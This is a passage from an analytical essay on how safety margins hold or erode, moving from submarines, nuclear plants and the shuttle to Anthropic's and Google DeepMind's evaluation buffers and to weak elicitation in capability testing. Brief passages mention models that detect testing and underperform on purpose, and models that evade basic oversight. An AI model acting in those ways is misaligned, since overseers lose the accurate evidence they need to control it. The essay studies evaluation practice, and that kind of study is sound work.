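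SUBSAFE still seems to work sixty years after the accident that prompted it. The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026) examined records for three submarines. In 2023 a squadron had judged one submarine's safety programme below standard and reported six deficiencies, which the crew corrected on time. Auditors from the Navy's engineering command had also made 15 recommendations to the office that manages attack submarines, which had dealt with all but one. Three submarines are a small sample, and good records don't prove that a hull is sound, but these records show that inspectors were still finding faults and getting them fixed.

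In nuclear power, one safety margin shrank because measurement improved. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to make operators analyse emergency cooling as if the reactor were running 2% above its licensed power, to allow for errors in measuring power. A Texas utility then installed a more accurate meter for the water flowing into its plant's steam system and asked for an exemption. NRC staff agreed that the rule needlessly restricted plants that could show a smaller error (NRC, 1999), and *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (NRC, 2000) let those plants use a smaller margin. A plant that can measure its power to within 0.6% needs an allowance of only 0.6%, so it can ask to raise its output by 1.4%.

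The NRC expected operators to need a licence amendment before they raised power, so it could examine the evidence first. It could also reverse its decision. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that in January 2004 the NRC let the Fort Calhoun plant raise its limit from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat. The operator then learned that its new flow meter might be inaccurate. On 7 May, before it had used the new limit, it asked to return to the old one, and the NRC agreed a week later.

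When the NRC proposed changing its original 2% margin, however, it could not find a documented reason for the figure. *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, reproduces the NRC's worry that the margin might have covered other uncertainties besides instrument error. If it did, a better meter would not justify removing the part that covered them. The NRC asked the public whether it had missed anything, but a written record of the reasons from 1974 would have been more useful.

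### What separated the successes from the failures

The managers who relaxed the shuttle's rules also had to get the shuttle launched. In SUBSAFE, a programme manager can't relax a requirement unless the organisation that owns it and the one that checks compliance both agree. The FAA and the NRC are separate from the companies that sell aircraft and electricity. A safety office alone doesn't create this separation. NASA set one up at its headquarters after Challenger, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, safety staff at its field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to judge.

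The most useful comparison comes from within NASA. Feynman found that a separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as a sceptical customer would, and that programmers took any error it found very seriously. He saw no gradual lowering of standards there, although managers had recently suggested cutting the tests. The software team worked for the same agency and faced the same launch dates as the engine and rocket teams. But software can fail in a simulator without hurting anyone, so its testers could get evidence much more easily than the O-ring engineers could.

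Aircraft manufacturers and reactor operators can also measure what their margins depend on. When Fort Calhoun's flow meter came into doubt, the operator knew which allowance it affected and by how much. NASA had no such measurement for the O-rings. It calculated a safety factor from damage that should not have occurred, and could not predict how bad the next damage would be.

The procedure for changing a margin also differed. A reactor operator has to present its evidence and wait for permission, while NASA managers could change the meaning of "failure" or "anomaly" in their own reviews, often with a launch a few weeks away. The cases where margins held usually combined separate control, good measurement and a formal procedure, so we can't tell from these cases which of the three matters most. The Board reports that 2.9% of Air Force rockets checked by the independent Aerospace Corporation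 failed, against 14.6% of commercial ones. Independent checking may explain some of that gap, but the two groups may also have differed in their rockets and budgets.

### The objection from hindsight

Investigators study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster. Other organisations may have accepted similar deviations for decades without harm, but nobody writes reports about them. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Rasmussen himself writes that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, so after any accident it is easy to find somebody who broke one. If investigators would also find broken rules in a safe plant, finding them after an accident does little to explain it.

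Some of the evidence survives this objection. Feynman found the same relaxation of standards in the shuttle's main engines, which did not cause the Challenger accident. He did not find it in the software, so he was not simply seeing decay everywhere. In 1999, before Columbia was lost, a review team warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk. While Columbia was still in orbit, the manager who chaired its mission team called the argument for flying after the October foam loss "lousy".

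The engineering cases show that margins can erode under pressure, and they show in some detail how. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the margins that people left alone. The successes are also a selected sample, because the Board chose SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation as models for having done well.

### How evaluation margins differ from schedule buffers

An evaluation margin and a schedule buffer both look like spare room to someone under pressure, and it is hard to prove that any particular part of either is necessary. Columbia's managers even dropped tests to save days, trading one kind of margin for the other.

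But people find out by the due date at the latest that a project has used up its buffer, while a model can cross a capability threshold without any visible effect. If the model can help someone make a weapon, months might pass before anyone tries to use it for that, and other safeguards might then stop them. Developers could take the absence of harm as evidence that the model is safe, as NASA took each successful landing as evidence that the shuttle was safe.

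A project can use up its whole schedule buffer and still succeed if it finishes on the promised date. An AI company can't use up its evaluation margin in the same way, because it doesn't know exactly where danger begins and may need the part that seems unused. Aircraft engineers have less of this problem because they can find a wing's limit by loading a test wing until it breaks.

AI capability also rises without anyone deciding to reduce the margin. Developers are trying to make their models more capable, and the improvements that make a model more useful can bring it closer to the threshold. By contrast, NASA's engineers were never trying to make the tank shed more foam, and the load on a wing does not grow because a rival builds a better aircraft. Margins may therefore erode more easily in AI than they did at NASA, where managers had to keep approving exceptions.

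### Three predictions for AI

If these pressures affect AI companies in the same way, developers will work right up to the trigger, the line at which precautions become compulsory and expensive, because they have little commercial reason to stop earlier. One model scoring just below the trigger would not show this, since any steadily improving series of models has to pass through that score. Better evidence would be a cluster of results just under the trigger, or companies starting to build safeguards only after a model reaches it. If companies routinely add safeguards while their models' scores are still low, the prediction is wrong.

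Companies will also loosen triggers more often than they tighten them when a product is waiting for release. NASA's changes to the turbine-blade rule all made it easier to keep flying. But counting changes in each direction can't test this on its own, because better measurement can justify a smaller margin. Hotte and Zobin's *Feasibility of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture for CANDU Reactors* reports that most American nuclear plants have used the smaller margin the NRC allows on that basis. The fair test is to compare changes a company makes just before a release with changes it makes when no release depends on them. If loosening is equally common in both, deadlines are probably not the cause.

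Margins will erode faster where whoever is responsible for them must also meet the deadline. The shuttle's managers were responsible for both, whereas its software testers and the Navy's compliance organisation were more independent. The similar distinction in AI would be between triggers that a company's own leaders can change before a release and triggers that they can change only with an outsider's consent. The outsider would also need its own money and the power to refuse, or it might do no better than NASA's safety offices.

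## What margins did AI companies write into their policies, and what became of them?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both originally wanted their tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. By the summer of 2026, neither company's policy set any numerical margin between the warning and that level. Dropping the number looks like erosion, although Anthropic published reasons for its changes and both companies also made some of their rules stricter.

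### Anthropic's first buffer

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the security around it.

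Anthropic could still overshoot by accident, because developers train models in discrete sizes and thorough tests take time. So it aimed for tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. It would run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Suppose danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, which puts the trigger at 100. A model at 99 units doesn't set it off. Anthropic can then train up to 396 units before the next test, which leaves the model a factor of about 1.5 below the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count as equal steps, the growth between tests has used

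log 4 / log 6 = 77%

of the buffer. The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover everything else, including any training that continues while the testers work.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) estimates that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. The estimate is the product of 4.2 for larger training runs, 2.8 for better algorithms and an informal guess of 3 for post-training enhancements. At that rate, the whole sixfold buffer equals about six months of progress, and the factor of 1.5 equals about six weeks. A month of testing would take up nearly three-quarters of those six weeks.

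Anthropic intended to use most of its buffer. If everything went to plan, it would train models that "just barely pass the test" for the next level, then pause until the safeguards were ready. A cluster of Anthropic models right at the trigger would therefore have suggested that the company was following its plan, not bending its rules. The plan would have worked as long as the last factor of 1.5 was big enough.

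Anthropic's definition of level 3 already accounted for cheap enhancements it knew about, so the buffer did not have to cover them. A model counted as level 3 if it could do something dangerous either immediately or after post-training work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that means less than $1 million of fine-tuning, prompting and tools. But Anthropic considered only the best techniques it knew of at the time, so the buffer still had to cover later inventions.

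The policy also contained a procedure for changing a trigger. If a model reached the trigger before the stronger security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk. It could write new tests and resume training only if the analysis showed that the old tests had left more than a sixfold buffer and that the model was not close to being dangerous. The board of directors had to approve the change before training resumed. This procedure comes close to a written definition of revision based on evidence, and it's stricter than any requirement NASA's managers had to meet before they redefined a cracked turbine blade.

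### The trigger for autonomy

Anthropic's trigger for autonomy shows how hard it was to turn the sixfold buffer into a test. The company listed five example tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. They included building a simple program that spreads itself across a small, poorly protected network and adding a hidden behaviour to an open model. The model got ten tries at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 per try, roughly the cost of an expert's eight-hour day. It passed a task if it succeeded at least once and reached the trigger if it passed at least half of the tasks.

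If a model succeeds on any one try with probability p, its chance of passing the task is

1 − (1 − p)^10

A model that succeeds on 10% of its tries therefore passes 65% of the time. Even at 7%, it passes about half the time, so it has a roughly even chance of reaching the trigger. Anthropic set the bar this low because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeded one time in ten.

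That test is cautious, but nobody knows how cautious it is in effective compute. Anthropic wrote that it chose the 50% figure to implement the safety buffer, but it didn't show that a model with that score was a factor of six in effective compute away from danger. Elsewhere in the same policy, it defined the dangerous ability as a "50% aggregate success rate" on these tasks. If that means succeeding on half of all tries, the trigger, at about 7%, is far below the 50% threshold. If it means passing half of the tasks, the trigger is the same as the threshold and there is no buffer.

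### Google DeepMind's first buffer

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, introduced in May 2024, set a longer interval. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design the tests so that it was confident they would flag a model before it came within a sixfold compute increase, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of a critical capability level.

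In the example with danger at 600 units, a model at 99 units may again go undetected. Google can then train it up to 594 units, almost at the threshold, before the next test. The interval uses log 6 / log 6, or 100%, of the buffer, which leaves no room for errors in the test. If the model sets off the alarm at that point, Google has no time to prepare safeguards. The company would have to stop work on the model, which the framework did provide for.

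This calculation is a little unfair to Google, because the factor of six was a minimum. A test that Google was confident would go off by 100 units might usually go off at 50. The buffer would then be twelvefold, and a sixfold interval would use 72% of it, slightly less than Anthropic's interval used. Google also counted reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and supporting software as part of a model's capability, so the buffer did not have to cover known enhancements. The numbers also describe a plan that Google hoped to implement by early 2025, not tests it was already running.

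Google had more freedom than Anthropic to respond to an alarm by changing the test. If a model set off an alarm before safeguards were ready, Google could put the model on hold or add protocols, such as more precise early warning tests. It did not first have to show that the old test had been too cautious, but the new protocols still had to keep models without safeguards below the critical level.

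### Why Anthropic gave up the number

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement to show that a model was "sufficiently" far below each threshold. Anthropic explained that new research kept making its specific testing methods obsolete, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how big the buffer should be.

In the October 2024 entry of its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but expected that it might need proper quantitative predictions later.

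In that domain, at least, the number described an intention, and deleting it removed no protection that anyone had measured. But being unable to measure a margin is not evidence that a smaller one is enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission let reactor operators shrink a margin after they had installed better meters, whereas Anthropic dropped its number because it had no good way to measure the margin. It could instead have kept a rough number and made it larger to account for the uncertainty.

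The new rule was stricter about uncertainty. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to make a positive case that a model was safe enough for its current safeguards, including evidence that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get dangerous help from a version of the model without its safety training. If Anthropic could not make the case, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. In 2023, scoring below the trigger had been enough to avoid this. Anthropic expected that it might have to apply stronger safeguards for a long time to models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold. In such cases, the new rule could give a bigger margin than the old one.

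Anthropic's later policy gave less protection against growth in a model's capabilities between tests. In 2023 Anthropic had the buffer, and it also made informal forecasts of its models' abilities to keep executives and the board informed. The later policy relied on informal forecasts for part of the protection the buffer had provided. Anthropic wrote that it would try to improve them "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they were not yet reliable enough. It also included some "headroom" in case a customer fine-tuned the model, or a thief stole and improved it, in the months after testing. It did not say how large this headroom was, and it called the effects of such changes very difficult to estimate.

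A footnote in version 2.2 also covers a model that is "just barely below the threshold", though it is hard to see how such a model could also count as sufficiently below it. The footnote leaves extra caution to the discretion of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, who may limit the model's further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. Under the 2023 policy, the model should have set off the alarm long before, at one-sixth of the dangerous level.

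Anthropic also changed who controlled the tests. In 2023 they were part of a document that the board had to approve. Anthropic found this impractical because its most accurate tests changed often, and from 2024 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough from a threshold. Before deploying the model, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The chief executive is also responsible for releasing products, so this change moved Anthropic closer to the arrangement that failed at NASA.

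Anthropic therefore adopted a stricter burden of proof but made the margin much harder for outsiders to check. In 2023 an outsider could at least have asked whether a test was triggered at one-sixth of the dangerous level. By 2025 outsiders had to judge the company's whole argument using only the summaries it published.

### From three months to six

In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval between full assessments from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval made its teams prioritise frequent tests over more thorough ones and over improving their methods. The company had recently finished one round three days late and said the extra time had improved the tests.

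A longer interval gives post-training enhancements more time to accumulate, so the margin must cover more of them, but better tests reduce the elicitation gap and measurement error that it must also cover. Anthropic informally guesses that enhancements are worth a factor of 3 per year. At that rate, three months of enhancements would be worth a factor of 3^(1/4), or about 1.3, and six months would be worth √3, or about 1.7.

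Anthropic kept the limit on effective compute, so a model could also grow by almost a factor of 4 before the next test. In the worst case, total growth between tests rises from a factor of about 5.3 (4 × 1.3) to about 6.9 (4 × 1.7). The old sixfold buffer would have covered the smaller factor but not the larger one. Anthropic dropped the buffer at the same time as it lengthened the interval, so it never had to reconcile the two.

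The increases are smaller at the average pace of 35 times a year. All kinds of progress together come to a factor of 2.4 over three months and 5.9 over six, and the six-month figure would just have fitted inside the old buffer. But Anthropic also allowed about a month to finish the tests and reach a decision, and seven months of progress come to a factor of 8, which is more than the buffer allowed.

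The longer schedule could still have been worthwhile. The extra three months of enhancements reduced the margin by a factor of about 1.3, and Anthropic would make up for that if the added time let its testers close an elicitation gap of the same size. That is quite plausible for teams that had been rushing. But Anthropic published no such comparison, so the evidence more strongly supports its conclusion that the old schedule was bad for the tests than its choice of six months.

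In 2023 the company wrote that higher safety levels might need wider margins, either through tests after every doubling of effective compute or through a larger buffer to allow for progress in post-training and elicitation. Its models became much more capable over the following year, but it doubled the calendar interval between tests and kept the compute interval at a fourfold increase.

### Moving the threshold

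A company can also change its margin by redefining what counts as dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to do the autonomy tasks no longer required level 3 safeguards. A model that could do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks would instead reach a "checkpoint". The company would then test it further and aim to have the stronger security ready or nearly ready.

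Anthropic said it had chosen the original level so that it would have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. It now believed that abilities at that level did not call for the stronger safeguards. This may well be right, since a program that can copy itself on a badly protected test network is still far from being able to survive on the open internet. But the company's summary of the change states this conclusion without giving the evidence for it, and the change replaced an automatic requirement with an aim. The same revision that relaxed this threshold also added one for AI systems that speed up AI research.

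In March 2025 Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below. It had decided that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and it promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise was clumsy, but it ensured that the company would define the next level's tests before it was likely to need them.

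The threshold for AI research has changed most often. In 2024, a model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or by causing "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress in one year. At 35 times a year, two years of growth is 35² = 1,225 times, which the company rounded to 1,000. In 2025, the company split these into separate thresholds and required stronger safeguards for dramatic acceleration than for automating the entry-level job.

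Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after Anthropic said it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had reached it. The threshold in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is met only if a company's models can replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly involve automation. For the second condition, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

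This double condition matters if progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose effective compute once grew 35-fold a year, and would now grow only 6-fold without AI's help but grows 36-fold with it. AI has doubled the rate of progress, since two years of 6-fold growth now happen in one (6² = 36), but progress is hardly faster than before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that the trend is then likely to continue rather than accelerate, and it wants the threshold to capture the start of rapid self-improvement. A critic could reply that a model able to double the pace of research would be dangerous if stolen, whatever the overall trend.

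The threshold has a kind of margin, because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing of 10 November, based on what it expected from future models. That makes it hard to argue that the company narrowed the definition in July simply to avoid crossing the threshold.

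Anthropic tightened its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in one respect and loosened it in another. In February 2026, it covered models that could significantly help a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, it has covered damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which is stricter. But a model must now be able to stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit, which is a higher bar than giving significant help. Anthropic said the new wording better fits the threat it is worried about. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has sections on this change and on the new AI research threshold, so the company was at least open about both changes.

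### Thresholds without specified tests

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising a particular distance between its models and a threshold. It wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and version 3.4 repeats this. Under the policy, developers should make a strong argument that their systems are safe, but may choose how. Anthropic acknowledged the drawback that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

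The consequences of crossing a threshold are also weaker. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful company paused while its rivals carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. A margin gives a company time to meet its obligations, so it is less useful when the company has fewer of them.

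Anthropic no longer needs advance warning of the lower of its two weapons thresholds, because it already applies the level 3 protections needed at that threshold and has promised to maintain or improve them. It still needs advance warning of the higher thresholds, where the recommended security would have to withstand much better-equipped attackers.

In exchange, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' abilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains. If it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model too. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that it has such a model in internal use and that the model could pose much greater risks from sabotage or automated research. Outsiders learn much more about the company's reasoning from these reports than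 they did from a sixfold buffer. But Anthropic writes the reports after choosing the tests, so they can't show whether it would have accepted different results as alarming.

A margin like this depends on the judgement of the people who run the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with taking bold stands that did it some harm, but considers its safety culture relatively strong and still inadequate. He also covers METR's questions about the methods behind the Risk Reports. Anthropic has made some concessions to such doubts. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

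The 2026 changes are the clearest case of erosion in Anthropic's policy. The company's argument about its competitors is a reason to accept more risk, and its argument about immature science is a reason to be uncertain, but neither is evidence that a model can safely come closer to a threshold. The policy no longer requires Anthropic to test as cautiously as before, though the company may still be doing so, in which case the actual distance may not have shrunk.

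### Google's alert thresholds and Tracked Capability Levels

The April 2026 version of Google's framework keeps the idea of a safety buffer but contains no figure for it. Google may base an alert threshold on test results, expert opinion or other information. Google no longer promises a full assessment after every sixfold increase in compute or every three months.

Google now assesses each new frontier model before releasing it outside the company. It reassesses later versions only if they have meaningfully better abilities and Google believes the improvement could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. This schedule fits the way companies release models, and a major improvement could trigger a new assessment in less than three months. But Google now has to judge whether an improvement is important before it runs the full tests, while under the old schedule the assessment would have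 happened regardless. A model's general test scores may not reveal a new dangerous ability.

Google is more specific about who might outdo its own testers at eliciting a model's abilities. For most dangers, it assumes that other people may put much more effort into this than Google put into its assessment, so its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into that than Google does. There it can also check whether its own research is speeding up. This is a sensible reason to allow less for weak elicitation in AI research than in other domains.

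However, Google has changed how it defines the danger in that domain. In 2024 a model reached the first critical level for AI research if it *could* significantly accelerate that research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. By 2026 a model reached it only if people had used it to accelerate AI development and progress had sped up substantially as a result. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models working together with people's existing workflows, so a test of a single model might well miss it. But months can pass between when a model becomes able to speed up research and when anyone sees the effect in the rate of progress, and Google lost that warning time unless it lowered its alert threshold to compensate.

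The same version introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical levels and cover harm that is significant but not severe. One applies to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other applies to "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it will significantly undermine human control.

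When a model reaches the tracked level for weapons, Google must develop safeguards and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it. At the critical level, Google must also produce a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. Google periodically assesses the risks of a model that reaches the stealth level, including the risks of using it inside the company. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

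This strengthens the policy, since Google has to act at a lower level of ability than before. It may also give the company practice with safeguards it will need later. Anthropic has written that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds for AI research, with less demanding precautions, but it had not done so by July.

A tracked level still doesn't replace the missing number, because it marks the start of a smaller danger and doesn't measure how far away the larger one is. Google sets alert thresholds only for the critical levels, so a model can reach a tracked level without first triggering a formal alert. Google also hasn't introduced tracked levels for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

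### The versions side by side

| Policy | Distance from trigger to threshold | When the company tests or reports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | 6× effective compute | Every 4× or 3 months | Thin: a full interval leaves a factor of 1.5 |
| Google 1.0, May 2024 | At least 6×, or 3 months of fine-tuning | Every 6× or 3 months | Thinner: a full interval may leave nothing |
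| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | "Sufficiently" below, with forecasts and headroom | Every 4× or 6 months | Stricter burden of proof, but no number; longer interval only partly justified |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 | None stated | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, plus some single-model analyses | Erosion of the written margin, with more disclosure |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | Alert threshold, no number | Before the first release, then after important improvements | Weaker written margin, but stronger where tracked levels apply |

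Most of the changes to the margins themselves gave the companies more freedom. The companies could defend this by pointing out that METR had advised developers to start cautiously. That defence works fairly well for Anthropic's autonomy trigger, which a model could set off while failing more than nine tries in ten, but not for the buffers, because neither company's were large to begin with.

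## How much of the margin can weak elicitation use up?

Weak elicitation alone can use up a whole evaluation margin without anyone noticing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures a model's hacking ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks the model completes four times out of five. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models' time horizon rises from about 2 hours to about 14 when each attempt can use 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) instead of 2.5 million. The increase comes from letting the same models work for longer.

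### Why a test gives a lower bound

If a model breaks into a test network, the tester knows that it can, but a failure shows only that it failed with those instructions, tools and budget. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has brought out everything a model can do, and further training or better tools may turn a failure into a success. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) likewise treats a success rate as describing a stated combination of model, tools, information and budget, "rather than an intrinsic property of the model".

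Statistics can set an upper limit for one such combination. Suppose a model fails a task on all five attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of five failures is

(1 − p)^5

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing five times in a row, so five failures don't rule out a success rate of almost half. Fifty failures in a row would lower the upper limit on the success rate to about 6%, but that limit applies only to the model as the testers ran it.

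A company that wants to show a model is below a capability threshold is arguing from the model's failures, which are weaker evidence than successes. Even a success is evidence only about the test, because a real attack may be harder or may offer an easier route that the testers never thought of.

### Where the gap comes from

Refusals can lower a model's score, but testers can avoid them by using a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't had the safety training. Removing refusals after that training doesn't work as well. Anthropic's evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, says that its method for removing refusals was worse than training a helpful-only version from scratch. The method could have damaged the model's abilities or made them harder to elicit, according to the passages quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

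Poor tools, unclear instructions and too few attempts also lower scores. A small token budget lowers them most on long tasks, because it runs out before the model can finish. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, and AISI estimates that a week's work would take billions. The longest tasks are often the ones most relevant to severe harm.

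Testers may also skip fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest number of examples. They may then miss an ability that the model rarely uses because nothing in the prompt calls for it. Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or even underperform on purpose.

Small losses from several of these causes can compound. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives the example of nine independent shortcomings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance and together preserve only 39% (0.9⁹). In practice the causes aren't independent, and a long run can partly make up for poor tools. But a team that considers each of its shortcuts minor may still have a large elicitation gap.

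### From 0.05 to 1.00 on the same test

In April 2024 Meta released *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests for language models. One test asked models to exploit buffer overflows, bugs that let a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. Barnett and Thiergart describe this as exploiting 5% of the vulnerabilities, but the score was an average that included partial credit, so the model may have fully exploited fewer than 5%. Meta concluded that language models still needed to improve before they could disrupt cyber attack and defence.

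Glazunov and Brand (2024), from Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. The model saw an entire program and had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning or trying an input to see what happened. They built Naptime, a system that gave the model a code browser, a debugger, a way to run short programs and an automatic check on its answers. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

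| GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, rerun by Google | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One attempt with good tools scored far higher than twenty attempts without them. All the successes with Meta's prompt earned only partial credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with further attempts. If a company had set a trigger of 0.5 on this test, GPT-4 Turbo would have scored a tenth of the trigger on Meta's version, even though it could already score well above the trigger with good tools.

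Instructions mattered too. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's original one included the fact that the model needed to exploit a bug. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence with this information, the score of Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over twenty attempts.

Better tools did much less for weaker models. With twenty attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 using Meta's prompt and 0.21 using Naptime, because it struggled to combine the tools reliably. A model may need a certain level of ability before better tools reveal much more capability. So a company can't measure the elicitation gap on an old model and assume the next model's gap will be the same size.

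High scores can also be misleading. In another part of the test, models had to crash a program, and GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 with Naptime and twenty attempts. But some of the programs crashed when given almost any unexpected character, and after Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, the score fell to 0.55. They also stressed that solving a puzzle known to contain a bug is very different from real security research, where much of the work is finding the right place to look. The original test badly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do on the puzzles, but even a perfect score didn't mean it was a dangerous hacker.

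### The gap in units of training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put many post-training enhancements on a common scale. They asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with an enhancement as an ordinary model trained with C′, the compute-equivalent gain is

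C′ / C

For example, researchers fine-tuned a model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On several benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20-fold.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks and required no training. Using a second model to pick the best of 100 answers gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, although some enhancements multiplied the compute needed to run the model by a hundred or more.

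Anthropic's first buffer could shrink to a factor of 1.5 by the time of the next test. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold gain is about four times as large as that remainder:

log 5 / log 1.5 ≈ 4.0

A twentyfold gain is more than seven times as large. Even with no growth between tests, a fivefold gain would use up 90% of the full sixfold buffer on a log scale.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic because its buffer didn't have to cover cheap enhancements it already knew about. Many of the gains are also narrow. Training a model to follow human instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 times at following instructions, but no gain on many other language benchmarks. Similarly, giving a model a better calculator might not improve its knowledge of viruses.

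Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than their own experiments, and they had little confidence in any individual figure. *Forecasting Future Gains Due to Post-Training Enhancements*, a later attempt to extend their work, found that the data were too thin for good forecasts. It called for experiments on how well enhancements combine and for direct tests of dangerous capabilities. A company therefore can't use the survey to decide how large its margin should be. But the survey does show that a factor of 1.5 would have been far too small if testers had missed even one typical enhancement in a dangerous field. Davidson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and suggested a "safety buffer".

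### What longer runs reveal

By 2026 researchers could measure much of the gap by letting models work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They deliberately used simple methods that would work on any task. They raised the token budgets, had each model summarise its earlier work when it ran short of memory, and let it submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted each task ten times and, in half of those attempts, received feedback on whether its answers were correct.

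| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
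| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

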